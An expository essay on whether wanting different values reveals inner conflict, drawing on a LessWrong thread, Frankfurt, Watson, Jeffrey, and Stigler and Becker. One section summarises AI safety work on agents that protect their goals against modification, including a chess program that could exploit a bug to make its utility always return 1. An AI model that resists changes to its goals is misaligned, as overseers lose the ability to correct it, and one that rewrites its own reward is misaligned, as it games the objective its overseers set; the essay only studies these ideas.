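# Endorsing a change in one's values and wanting one: whether the wish reveals conflicting preferences

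## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

People sometimes wish that they valued different things. Often the wish is about food. For example, someone who eats more than they think is good for them may wish that a second helping didn't appeal to them. Philosophers and theorists of rationality disagree about what such a wish reveals. According to the conflict view, wanting one's values to change always shows that one already has conflicting preferences. Part of the person prefers eating less, another part prefers eating more, and that conflict produces the wish. According to the endorsement view, a person whose present preferences don't conflict can still want or approve of some changes in their values, because the change would be useful or would come about in a way they trust. The wish may then be a single preference about another preference. In this report, a value is something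 a person cares about that guides their choices, and "preference" means the same thing except where the difference matters.

Dieting is a common example. According to the University at Buffalo's *Thoughts drive dieting plans but feelings drive dieting behavior* (2015), a majority of American adults have dieted to lose weight at some point, and about a third are dieting at any given time. These people want to weigh less, and presumably most of them want to eat less, but they might be content to keep a large appetite and resist it. The puzzle concerns people who want the appetite itself to shrink.

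### An exchange on LessWrong

Both views appeared in a short argument on the internet forum LessWrong, under a post of 8 December 2011 by Phil Goetz. The post, *Value evolution* (Goetz, 2011), attacked the idea that reflection has improved human morality. Its target was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal from the AI safety literature that asks what humans would want if they knew more and their values had settled. Goetz thought some of the proposal's appeal came from a belief in moral progress, and argued that nobody could have evidence for such progress. If a society agreed that some other set of values was superior, Goetz wrote, it would adopt them, and in fact "would already have those values, prior to agreeing." Applied to one person, the same reasoning leaves very little room for wishing to have other values, because judging them better would already mean holding them.

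The computer scientist Paul Christiano replied by asking whether Goetz would grant that a person can have reflective preferences about how their values should change in the future. Christiano would not want an antagonist to change his values, but he would want them to change if he thought for a long time and decided that he valued something different. If so, he said, a person can also have preferences about how their values could have changed in the past, and can call some processes of change good and others bad.

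A respondent in the *Value evolution* thread answered "No," writing that to have a preference about how your values should change "means you have conflicting values." Probably the conscious person values one preference more and the unconscious person values another more. The respondent's example was people who "wish they could eat less." On this account, the mind wants smaller meals and the body wants larger ones.

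The respondent asserted without qualification that there is a conflict, but said only that it is "probably" between the conscious and the unconscious. Showing that the unconscious is not involved would therefore not refute the main claim, that there is a conflict. The example also fits that claim less well than it seems to. People who wish they *could* eat less may be wishing for more self-control, or for a job without free food, and neither is a wish to have different values.

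A third commenter thought the two were talking past each other, because "way" can mean either the direction in which values change or the means by which they change. Christiano doesn't say in either case which values he would end up with.

The exchange consists of a few short comments, and none of the three participants defined "preference" or "conflict". Much of their disagreement depends on the definitions of these terms.

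### What counts as a preference, and as a conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y," such as preferring tea to coffee. Wanting cake or wanting to be thin is not a preference in this sense, because neither desire compares two options. A person can want both and still have a definite preference about what to do at dinner. Competing desires are ordinary, since almost every choice involves giving up something one wanted. If conflict meant only competing desires, the conflict view would be true of nearly everyone nearly all the time and would reveal nothing special about wishing to change.

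Conflicting *preferences* are a stranger thing. Write A ≻ B for "the person prefers A to B." Logicians usually take the following rule to be part of what the word means:

A ≻ B → not (B ≻ A)

They call it asymmetry, and it means that one person at one moment cannot prefer eating less to eating more and also prefer eating more to eating less. So anyone who speaks of conflicting preferences has to say whose preferences they are, and when. They might belong to the same person at different times, as when somebody resolves at breakfast to skip dessert and orders it that evening. Or they might belong to different parts or processes within the person. A preference that belongs to a part, and not to the person as a whole, is a sub-preference. In the LessWrong respondent's description, the mind wants less and the body wants more, and both of these are sub-preferences.

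It also requires that preferences be states of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice and leaving mental states out. On that definition, a person who takes the second helping when they could have left it prefers taking it, and a losing preference that never shows in behaviour does not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him this far. Both views in the present dispute would be hard to state on his definition. The conflict view needs a losing preference that is real although the person does not act on it, and the endorsement view needs preferences about one's own preferences, which are hard to infer from what a person chooses.

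### Fundamental and derived preferences

Some preferences rest on others. A commuter who prefers the 8:10 train to the 8:25 probably does so only because they prefer arriving on time to arriving late and believe that only the earlier train will get them there on time. This is a derived preference, one that a person holds because of a more fundamental preference together with beliefs. Many writers call such preferences instrumental. A fundamental preference, usually also called "terminal" or "intrinsic," does not rest on any other preference. Liking the smell of old books better than the smell of perfume is a plausible example. A person might be able to say what caused the liking, perhaps a happy childhood in a second-hand bookshop, but most people could not justify it by something else they want.

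There is a simple argument that everyone has some fundamental preferences. Ask a person why they prefer one thing to another, then ask the same about the preference they cite, and keep going. Either the chain stops, or it comes back round to where it began, or it never ends. A finite brain cannot store an endless chain, and a circle justifies nothing. So it stops somewhere. (The argument does assume that justification cannot run in a circle, and some philosophers doubt this.)

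Philosophers who study preference change use an example with two lottery tickets to show how a derived preference can change while the more basic preferences behind it stay the same. Someone offers you one of two tickets, and you have no reason to favour either. Then you learn which ticket is the winner, and you prefer that one.

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, each ticket's expected utility is its chance of winning. If that chance is 0.001 per cent for both tickets, each has an expected utility of 0.00001, and you are indifferent between them. Then you hear that the winning number is 12345, the number you read on the left-hand ticket. Allowing for a small chance that you misheard, the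 left ticket's chance of winning rises to 99.999 per cent and its expected utility to 0.99999, while the right ticket's falls to almost nothing. You now strongly prefer the left ticket, although the utilities you assign to winning and losing have not changed.

Nobody would suspect an inner conflict in someone choosing between the two tickets who hopes to come to prefer the right one. So if the conflict view covers every change of preference, it looks wrong about derived preferences, and its defenders would do better to limit it to fundamental ones. The appetite for food is a harder case partly because it is not obvious whether it is a derived or a fundamental preference.

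A change caused by new information is not always derived, either. Suppose an outgoing person reads in a letter that someone they loved has died, and loses all taste for company. The news changed their preference without showing that parties were a poor means to something else they wanted. A change is derived only if the information affects the preference by way of some more fundamental preference, as the winning number does, rather than changing a fundamental preference directly.

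### Second-order desire, endorsement and reflective equilibrium

A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette and wants not to want it. This example somewhat favours the conflict view, because most smokers who feel this way also want to stop smoking, so their desires conflict whenever someone offers them a cigarette. One of the commenters on *Value evolution* gave a more neutral example. People have admired Sparta for over two thousand years, and many of them have, in the commenter's phrase, "valued valuing" courage and discipline. They would take a pill that made them care about courage as much as a Spartan did. Such an admirer may have no conflicting preference, only a moderate regard for courage and a wish that it were greater.

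Endorsement is approval of a value, or of a change in values, that survives the person's own reflection. Suppose somebody loves buying second-hand furniture but also wants enough space to walk across their living room. They can hold the second value fixed and use it to assess the first. If they conclude that they would be better off liking second-hand furniture less, and still think so after considering the pleasure they would lose, they endorse the change. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss whether people can doubt their values. Hanson says one reason to make such checks is that much of what is in people's minds got there hastily and without careful thought.

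Endorsing a change is weaker than wanting one. A person about to move abroad may expect that in ten years they will prefer the new country's food to the food they grew up with. On reflection, they may find nothing wrong with this change and endorse it, yet feel no eagerness for it. The conflict view is about wanting, so it could be true even if people calmly endorse many changes they do not particularly want.

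Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's values and judgements fit together and further reflection would not change them. For example, someone might believe that one must always keep a promise, but also think a friend was right to miss a promised lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital. To resolve the conflict, this person might weaken the rule about promises or decide that the friend did wrong, and then test the result on other cases. They reach equilibrium on the matter when further thought would lead to no more revisions.

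Goetz's post describes the virtues of the *Iliad* as close to reflective equilibrium, but readers were unsure whether Goetz meant the term in its standard sense. One commenter objected that the standard sense requires a person to expose their views to serious criticism from other moral perspectives, which nobody in the *Iliad* does. The objection is reasonable. Values can be stable because they have withstood challenge or because nobody has challenged them, and we can infer much about what further reflection would do only if they have withstood challenge.

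### Three questions about one wish

With these terms in hand, the question about the reluctant eater divides into three, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The wish and the appetite are logically consistent on their own. Let M be taking the second helping and L leaving it. The appetite is the preference M ≻ L. The wish is a preference for being a person who prefers L over being a person who prefers M. Asymmetry rules out ranking the same pair in both orders, but the appetite and the wish rank different pairs. To derive a contradiction, defenders of the conflict view have to add a premise, for instance that anyone who prefers to prefer L already prefers L. People also often have no settled ranking of two options, sometimes because they have not thought about them enough, and a wish to care more about one option might be a wish to form one.

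Whether the wish involves a psychological conflict depends on how the person's mind works, so evidence is relevant to that question in a way that it isn't to the logic of the wish. Marc Kiviniemi, a public health researcher, sees "a disconnect" between how many Americans have tried to lose weight and how many are overweight. According to the headline of the University at Buffalo release on his work, plans come from thoughts and behaviour comes from feelings, which sounds like two sources of motivation in one person. But biology and environment also affect the outcome, according to the release, so the population figures alone cannot show that dieters are in conflict with themselves. Some may follow their plan faithfully and lose very little weight.

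A person can also have inconsistent preferences without any inner struggle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Most theorists regard circular preferences like hers as a failure of rationality. Yet she need not feel torn, since each trade looks to her like an improvement.

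Whether changing would be rational is a separate question from whether the wish to change reveals a conflict. Somebody torn between smoking and quitting may have excellent reasons to get rid of the craving, while somebody who wholeheartedly wishes to become more trusting may be about to buy a used car, when more trust could get them cheated. Assessing either change also requires deciding which values to use, because the person's present values and the ones they would have afterwards may rank the outcomes differently.

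## The argument that wanting different values shows inner conflict

The LessWrong respondent who told Christiano "No" gave a conclusion and an example, but hardly any argument. Another commenter under Goetz's post came closer to supplying one. A person cannot consistently prefer a change such as eating more fish, this commenter wrote, because "if I wholeheartedly preferred that then I'd already be eating more fish." With the missing steps added, the argument goes like this:

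1. Whoever wholeheartedly prefers X already ranks X first.
2. Wanting one's values to move towards X is ranking X higher than one's present values do.
3. So a person who wants their values to move towards X both does and does not rank X first.
4. The best explanation is that different parts of the person hold two different preferences.

X can be, for example, fish, courage or a smaller dinner. Step 4 is a guess about how minds work, and there is nothing for it to explain unless steps 1 to 3 are true.

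### A calculation with meat and fish

The argument is more persuasive with numbers. Suppose an agent values eating meat at 10 and eating fish at 6, and always eats whichever it values more, so it eats meat. Someone offers it a pill that would swap the two values. After taking the pill, it would eat fish and value it at 10. But the agent has to decide by its current values, which put fish at only 6. That is 4 less than it gets from meat, so it refuses the pill.

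Nothing depends on the particular numbers. Let u be the agent's present utility function and v any other utility function it might come to have. Write a(u) for the available act that u ranks highest, and a(v) for the one that v ranks highest. Then, for every v,

u(a(u)) ≥ u(a(v))

The proof is that a(u) is by definition the act with the highest u, so a(v) cannot have a higher one. The two sides are equal when the new values would lead to the same act, or to one that the agent now considers exactly as good. A pill that raised the value of meat from 10 to 12 would not change what the agent eats for dinner, so the agent would have no reason to want or refuse it.

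An agent of this kind never wants different values for the sake of what they would lead it to do. People do want different values, so they must differ from this agent somehow. Defenders of the conflict view have an explanation ready: a person has more than one u, and one of them favours fish. But the inequality rests on four assumptions, and a person who wants different values might be violating any of them:

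- Outcomes depend on which acts the agent performs and not on which values it holds. (If someone will pay the agent to love fish, the sum comes out differently.)
- The agent acts on its values.
- It knows what its values are.
- Its values are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

A person's preferences can be incomplete without conflicting. Someone who has never eaten squid may have no view on whether it is better or worse than fish, so coming to prefer squid would not be a loss by their present values.

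### Agents that protect their goals

The same reasoning is well known in AI safety. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their own goals unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

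Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one of their models, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They assumed that utility does not depend on the modifications themselves, which corresponds to the assumption above that outcomes depend only on acts. They concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite its own goals is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a rewrite would affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that a forward-looking agent will not choose to modify its utility function, but its proof showed only that at least one optimal policy involves no modification. Everitt and colleagues showed that this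 is essentially true of all optimal policies.

One of their examples shows why the agent has to use its current goals. A chess-playing program gets rewards for winning, and it discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Exploiting the bug looks terrible if the program rates futures by its current goal of winning games, because afterwards it would have no reason to win any. If it instead rated each future by the utility function it would have in that future, exploiting the bug would look perfect.

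Someone who wishes for a smaller appetite may be picturing how contented they would feel with one. Wanting to be contented later is a value they have now, and the contentment would come from having the smaller appetite as well as from eating less. For this person, outcomes depend on the appetite itself as well as on how they act.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that giving up a goal is not irrational, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper disagreed, using the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. The critic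 argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

The critic seems to be right about Marian, whose goal is to have a blue wall, not just to paint for as long as she feels like it. But the conflict view doesn't depend on whether the critic is right. If a blue wall is all Marian cares about, it is puzzling why she would *want* to drop her goal, even if she could do so without being irrational.

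### Does preferring something mean choosing it?

The fish commenter infers what people wholeheartedly prefer from what they eat. Whether this is legitimate depends on what a preference is.

Samuelson's idea of defining preference by choice grew into revealed preference theory. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) describe and reject its strictest form, in which a person strictly prefers one option to another if and only if they never choose the other when both are available. This definition makes step 1 true almost automatically, because if preferring fish just is choosing fish, nobody can prefer fish and keep choosing meat. But defenders of the conflict view also need a losing preference that the person does not act on, and the definition rules that out. Even if the reluctant eater buys a drug that suppresses hunger, the purchase reveals only a preference for the drug over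 the money, which does not conflict with taking second helpings.

Strohmaier and Messerli favour a mentalist account, on which preferences are mental states that compare two options and cause choices when conditions are right. Their main argument is that preferences are supposed to explain behaviour. If someone plays Bowie and not the Backstreet Boys because she prefers Bowie, her preference must be more than her habit of playing Bowie, or it couldn't explain why she plays him. On this account, people can prefer fish and still eat meat, for instance because the fishmonger is closed or because they mistake a meat pie for a fish pie. This makes step 1 ambiguous. If "ranks X first" describes a person's mental ranking, step 1 is trivially true and doesn't imply anything about what they eat. If it describes their choices, step 1 is a generalisation with exceptions.

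Weakness of will is the most famous exception. A diner judges that fruit would be better, all things considered, but orders cake. If this can happen, it violates the assumption that agents act on their values. Suppose the diner values fruit at 10 and cake at 6 but gives in and eats cake. A pill that made fruit irresistible would bring them 10 instead of 6, so the calculation now favors taking it. Their good reason to want a different craving comes from a single ranking in which fruit always comes first.

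Defenders of step 1 can reply that the diner's ranking changed when the dessert trolley arrived. Economists often model temptation in this way. In *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an agent first decides what to find out about its options and later chooses among them. Between the two stages, the weight it gives to one attribute may change, perhaps because of illness, job loss or temptation. A sophisticated agent, unlike a naive one, foresees this change and may deliberately stay ignorant of the attribute, much as a dieter might avoid finding out how good a restaurant's cakes are. At each stage the agent acts on its current preference, so step 1 still holds.

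But if the dieter's ranking changes with temptation, they don't hold two conflicting preferences at either time. At noon, they rank fruit first and wish that their evening self would do the same. At eight o'clock, they rank cake first. These rankings differ, but the conflict view was about conflicts among the preferences a person already has. This looks like the most serious problem for the argument. If the dieter can act against their own ranking, step 1 is false, and if their ranking changes with temptation, step 3 doesn't follow. Defenders could extend the conflict view to disagreements between a person's earlier and later selves, but then every change of taste that a person foresees and dislikes would be an inner conflict.

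Habit raises a milder version of the same difficulty. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, point out that making decisions is itself costly, so that relying on habit is often sensible. Their example is a shopper who buys one unit of something at regular intervals and can either compare prices every time or go back to the same shop for a while. Say that comparing prices takes 8 dollars' worth of time, a bag of coffee costs 4 dollars, and the price at the usual shop creeps up by 1 per cent with each purchase. In their model the best number of purchases between comparisons, r, depends on the cost of searching C, the price p and the rate of increase δ:

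r = √(2C / δp) = √(16 / 0.04) = 20

By the twentieth bag, the shopper is paying about a fifth more than at the start. They would prefer a cheaper bag and do not buy one, but their preferences do not conflict, because they simply have a good reason not to think about coffee very often. Some people who wish they ate more fish may be in the same position, still using a shopping list they last revised years ago.

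### Tastes that never change

Stigler and Becker discussed habit as part of a much bolder thesis, that tastes hardly change at all. Their title means "there is no disputing about tastes," which people usually take as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be about tastes. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that arguing about tastes is as pointless as arguing about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

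To make this plausible, they distinguish the things people buy from the things people ultimately want, and call the latter "commodities". A household produces commodities for itself out of purchased goods, time and skill. For example, music appreciation requires hours of listening and a trained ear. Listening also trains the ear, so each hour yields more appreciation than the last. People who hear a lot of good music therefore tend to consume more music appreciation because they can produce it in less time, even though their taste for it hasn't changed.

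Heroin has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it now makes it more expensive to produce later. Suppose a user begins with 10 units of euphoria a week at one dose each, and after a year each unit takes two doses. If the user cuts back only to 8 units, weekly heroin use rises from 10 doses to 16. An observer would say that the user has developed a taste for heroin. According to Stigler and Becker, the taste for euphoria is constant and the user responds only weakly to its rising price.

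They treat fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction, and clothes provide it only if they are new in a way that others will soon approve of. Styles therefore have to keep changing even though the desire for distinction stays the same. This would explain why fashions occur mainly in things that other people can see and that do not last long, such as clothes, and not in things like automobile pistons.

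If all this is right, wishes for different values have to be described differently. A man who wishes he liked opera has much the same underlying tastes as his opera-loving neighbour, and lacks only the neighbour's years of practice. He wants opera to be easier to enjoy, rather as he might want the tickets to be cheaper. This supports step 1 of the argument for the conflict view, because people who maximise one stable utility function do choose what they rank first. But it undermines step 2, because the man thinks it would be nice to be better at enjoying opera without ranking it any higher than his present values do.

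Addicts fit the theory less well. In the model, a user who foresees heroin's harmful effects and takes it anyway is better off than if someone had prevented it, and would be better off still if a technology such as methadone reduced those effects. So the user can want euphoria with less harm, but the model has no room for wanting not to want euphoria, which is roughly what a reluctant addict seems to want. This does not refute Stigler and Becker on their own terms, since they set out to explain behaviour, not wishes, but it makes their theory a poor guide to what such wishes reveal.

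Strohmaier and Messerli object that people's preferences may change even if a model with stable preferences can describe their behaviour, because many different models can fit the same behaviour. If preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heavy use of heroin, which interferes with the brain, left every fundamental preference intact. They make a similar point about growing up and pregnancy. They also question whether the stable-taste theory is simpler, since it avoids changes of taste only by adding euphoria, social distinction and assumptions about how strongly people respond to prices. These additions can be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

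The objection is convincing for heroin, which changes preferences through a known physical mechanism. It is weaker for fashion, and Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge that someone too ready to see changing preferences might miss the role of social distinction. Stigler and Becker say that the general thesis cannot be proved directly and that the choice between approaches should depend on which gives more useful results, but an assumption that is useful for predicting cigarette sales may still be false of the smokers.

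### Wanting a value and having it

Step 2 treats a wish about one's values as a ranking of X. The admirers of Sparta reply that the two are different. Suppose an admirer gives courage a weight of 3 and comfort a weight of 5, but would like to give courage a weight of 8. No pill can make that change, so the admirer goes on valuing courage less than they would like to, as the commenter on Goetz's post observed. If step 2 were right, wanting the weight to be 8 would already amount to ranking courage above comfort. Yet the admirer still acts on a weight of 3 and chooses comfort.

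The commenter thought that Goetz had confused these levels when he claimed that a society which agreed that other values were superior would already have them. A society can agree that a value is worth having without having it, just as a person can agree that French is worth speaking without being able to speak it.

Defenders of the conflict view can use the inequality to answer this. By the admirer's present values, taking the pill would mean giving up comfort worth 5 for courage worth 3, a loss of 2. If the admirer would take it anyway, they must care about something that gives them a reason to. They may care about courage itself more than a weight of 3 suggests, in which case there may be a conflict after all. Or they may like the idea of being someone who loves courage. Then they care about which values they hold as well as what they do, and the inequality doesn't apply to them. The commenter's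 phrase "valued valuing" suggests the second motive, but real admirers of Sparta probably include people with each, and the example doesn't show which is more common.

Another commenter in Goetz's thread objected that the reasoning proves too much. Goetz had challenged readers to describe a whole society that believes for a hundred years that its ancestors' values were superior, without changing its own. Such a society is hard to imagine, but the commenter replied that it is just as hard to describe one that thinks its ancestors' *opinions* were better than its own and still keeps its own. If the first difficulty shows that there can be no evidence of moral progress, the second should show that there can be no evidence that knowledge has improved, and hardly anyone would accept that.

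Applied to one person, the comparison shows where the argument goes wrong. Someone who is convinced that whales are mammals already believes it, but someone can want more accurate beliefs about whales without already having them or holding two conflicting sets of beliefs. The argument is most plausible when the person can name the belief or value they would end up with.

The commenter eventually thought of a case, though they called it a bit of a cheat. Suppose archaeologists found compelling evidence that a society 8,000 years ago had technology far ahead of ours, but found no trace of its scientific theories. We would be fairly sure that some of our beliefs were false and that those people had known better, but we couldn't say which beliefs. Similarly, we might learn that our distant ancestors were much kinder, happier and more prosperous than we are, in similar circumstances and with the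 same kind of brain. People who believe in objective moral facts could then reasonably suspect that their ancestors had better values, but they couldn't adopt those values.

Beliefs are accurate or inaccurate because of how the world is, but philosophers disagree about whether anything makes values right or wrong in the same way. The commenter doubted that there are objective moral facts and did not strongly object to Goetz's conclusion. The comparison gives a reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't settle whether there has been any moral progress.

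### Is there a contradiction?

Even if steps 1 and 2 were true, they wouldn't quite imply step 3, because an agent can rank something higher without ranking it first. An agent that values meat at 10 and fish at 6 might want to value fish at 8, perhaps to enjoy Fridays more, and meat would come first before and after. To find a contradiction here, one would have to say that the agent values fish at both 6 and 8. That assumes the numbers are real quantities in the agent's mind, which is a much stronger assumption than that the agent has a ranking.

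The contradiction also depends on the kind of preference involved. Strohmaier and Messerli note that asymmetry is less plausible for defeasible preferences, ones that other considerations can outweigh. Someone can prefer fish for heart health, prefer meat for its taste, and prefer meat overall. "Wholeheartedly" in step 1 suggests an overall preference, but the wish in step 2 is often only defeasible. The reluctant eater would like a smaller appetite for health reasons, but might decline one if it meant food gave them no pleasure. In that case the argument shows only that the person has competing desires.

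That leaves people who seem to prefer the small dinner overall and also to prefer the large one overall. Preference is asymmetric, so a person cannot prefer each dinner to the other unless the two preferences belong to different parts of the person. But we can also avoid the contradiction by giving up a premise instead of dividing the person. Weakness of will is a reason to doubt that people always choose what they rank first, and the case of the admirers of Sparta is a reason to doubt that wanting a value is the same as having it.

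## Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of what a person is on the difference between wanting something and wanting to want it. Other animals have desires, and some even seem to deliberate, but according to Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, only humans appear to want different desires from the ones they have. The essay is about free will, but its examples are useful for asking whether such wishes reveal a conflict, because Frankfurt spells out which desires each person has.

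### Frankfurt's physician and three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as take a drug. Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly, so people can want to do something without knowing it, or even when they would rather die than do it. A person's *will*, in his sense, is the desire that actually moves them to act. Someone who firmly intended to stay sober but then had a drink had the will to drink.

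Wanting to have a desire can mean wanting to feel its pull or wanting it to be one's will. Frankfurt calls the latter a second-order volition.

Frankfurt describes a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The physician therefore wants to crave it, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he can't. His desires don't conflict now. If he gets his wish, the craving will conflict with his desire to stay clean, and he hopes to have that conflict. Frankfurt concludes that wanting to want the drug does not entail wanting it.

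Defenders of the conflict view could reply that the physician only wants to sample a feeling. Frankfurt partly anticipates this reply, since he says that the physician wants a real inclination to take the drug as well as the sensations. But values guide choices, and the physician doesn't want the craving to guide any of his. The case therefore refutes the conflict view as a claim about desires in general, but is weaker evidence against it as a claim about values.

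The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it with everything he can think of, and always loses. He has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. He also has a second-order volition, because he wants to be moved by the desire to refrain. In having that volition he sides with one of the two desires, but they would conflict even without it.

Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of its desires moves it. On his account, all non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton addict can still reason carefully about how to get the drug. Like the unwilling addict, he may want both to take it and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire is stronger, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle.

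The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. His second-order volition agrees with his will, and Frankfurt describes no conflict in him. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

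Frankfurt's essay also contains what may be the best argument *for* the conflict view. Suppose a man wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt says that he must already have that desire, because nobody can coherently want to be moved by a desire they don't have. If the man is reading the news instead, whatever desire keeps him reading competes with his desire to work. By the same reasoning, anyone whose will differs from the will they want has competing first-order desires.

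This result holds, but it is too weak to establish the conflict view. Frankfurt uses "want" so broadly that the man's desire to work might be very feeble, and he might prefer, all things considered, to go on reading. He would then have competing desires without conflicting preferences. Frankfurt also mentions a possible exception in a footnote. Someone might admire another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, without knowing what that is. It doesn't follow that he already has the desire he wishes for.

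### Does the second-order desire have special authority?

The unwilling addict might say that the craving is not really his own and that he takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt thinks this makes sense because the addict has identified himself with the desire to refrain by forming a second-order volition in its favour. On this account, the conflict is between the addict and a force he disowns.

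Watson (1975) replied in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so adding such volitions to a conflict merely increases "the number of contenders" and gives none of them a special place. Suppose the unwilling addict also has a faint wish to be moved by his craving, because he thinks addiction suits a poet. He now has two conflicting second-order desires. If he doesn't care which wins, he is a wanton one level up. If he does care, the desire that settles the matter is third-order, and we can ask the same question about it.

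Frankfurt anticipated this regress and held that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. On his view, if someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work, the question of whether they want to want to want this does not arise. Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission that higher-order desire was never the important idea, since stopping at the second level is as arbitrary as stopping at any other. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, agrees that the solution has a "makeshift or stopgap air" and compares it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which kept paradoxes out of set theory by forbidding the self-referring expressions that produced them.

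*Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity* (Enríquez, 2017) traces how Frankfurt revised his account after objections from Watson and others. He moved from second-order desires to decisive and wholehearted identification, and later to things a person cannot help willing. To be wholehearted is to be undivided about which side of a conflict one is on. In his later work, Frankfurt compared identification to checking a sum. Stopping because one is bored is arbitrary, but stopping because one is confident that further checks would give the same answer is not.

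This helps with the regress, because being undivided is not a further desire that might need support from another. It also reveals an ambiguity in the argument about fish. The commenter on Goetz's post said that anyone who wholeheartedly preferred eating more fish would already be eating it. But in Frankfurt's sense, an addict can be wholeheartedly against his craving and still take the drug every day. He is undivided about what he wants his will to be, but his first-order desires still conflict. So being wholehearted about a change in one's desires doesn't guarantee that the change has happened.

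Watson distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He places no value on doing it, not even a small value that larger ones outweigh. Watson also contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work with a celibate who thinks that sex is good but abstinence is better. Only the celibate thinks he gives up something good by abstaining.

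Watson takes a person's values to be the ends and principles that they would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good life. Their motives overlap with their values but also include appetites, passions and habits from their upbringing. He thinks that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should win. Once they have judged that they should leave the racquet alone, they want the urge not to move them to act. This second-order volition comes from the judgement and doesn't give the judgement its authority.

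If Watson is right, the squash player's wish to be rid of his urge reveals a conflict between his values and the urge, not between two of his values. This doesn't fully support either side in the dispute between Christiano and his LessWrong respondent. The respondent was right that such a person has an opposing motive, but calling it a conflicting *value* gives a passing urge more standing than the player himself gives it.

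### Preferences about preferences

The logician and philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated the subject formally in "Preferences Among Preferences" (1974). As Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains, Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref," that joins two sentences to make a longer one. Since the result is itself a sentence, it can appear on either side of another "Pref." Let S be "she smokes" and A be "she abstains." A reluctant smoker's preferences are then:

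S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

She prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would prefer to have the opposite preference. The two lines don't contradict each other because they rank different pairs, as the reluctant eater's appetite and wish do. The second line includes A Pref S, the preference for abstaining, only as something she would like to be true.

One can check that such a smoker is consistent by ranking combinations of what she does and what she prefers doing. Suppose she now values them like this:

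| What she does | What she prefers doing | Value to her now |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstaining | 10 |
| Smokes | Smoking | 6 |
| Abstains | Smoking | 3 |
| Smokes | Abstaining | 0 |

Tonight she prefers smoking, and she can't change that before she finishes her coffee. Smoking is worth 6 to her and not smoking is worth 3, so she smokes. She would still rather be the person in the top row. These preferences form one complete ranking without cycles, and we don't need to divide her into parts to explain them.

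The table also fits a modest account of what second-order preferences contribute to instrumental rationality, the part of rationality concerned with taking effective means to one's ends. On this account, a second-order preference neither overrules the first-order one nor adds weight to the preference the person would like to have. The smoker's wish to prefer abstaining therefore gets no special weight when she decides whether to light a cigarette. It matters when she considers doing something that would change her preferences or keep them as they are, and it belongs in her overall ranking along with everything else she cares about. For example, a course of hypnosis with a 50 per cent chance of making her prefer abstaining (and then abstain) is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to her. This is 2 more than she gets from carrying on as she is, so she should take the course if its drawbacks come to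 less than 2 on the same scale.

In an example from the same literature, a man wants a Porsche and also wants not to want one. He might reasonably conclude that he should give up the second-order desire, the wish not to want the car, because it is spoiling his fun. If second-order preferences automatically took priority over first-order ones, he could never reach this conclusion.

One objection to modelling reluctant smokers and addicts in Jeffrey's way is that, on plausible assumptions, even a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. The inequality about meat and fish supports this objection if the smoker ranks smoking above abstaining whatever she prefers. The objection doesn't apply to the smoker in the table, because she ranks smoking higher only *given* that she prefers it. Whether real smokers are like her is an open question, but many say they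 would be happy to abstain if they stopped wanting to smoke.

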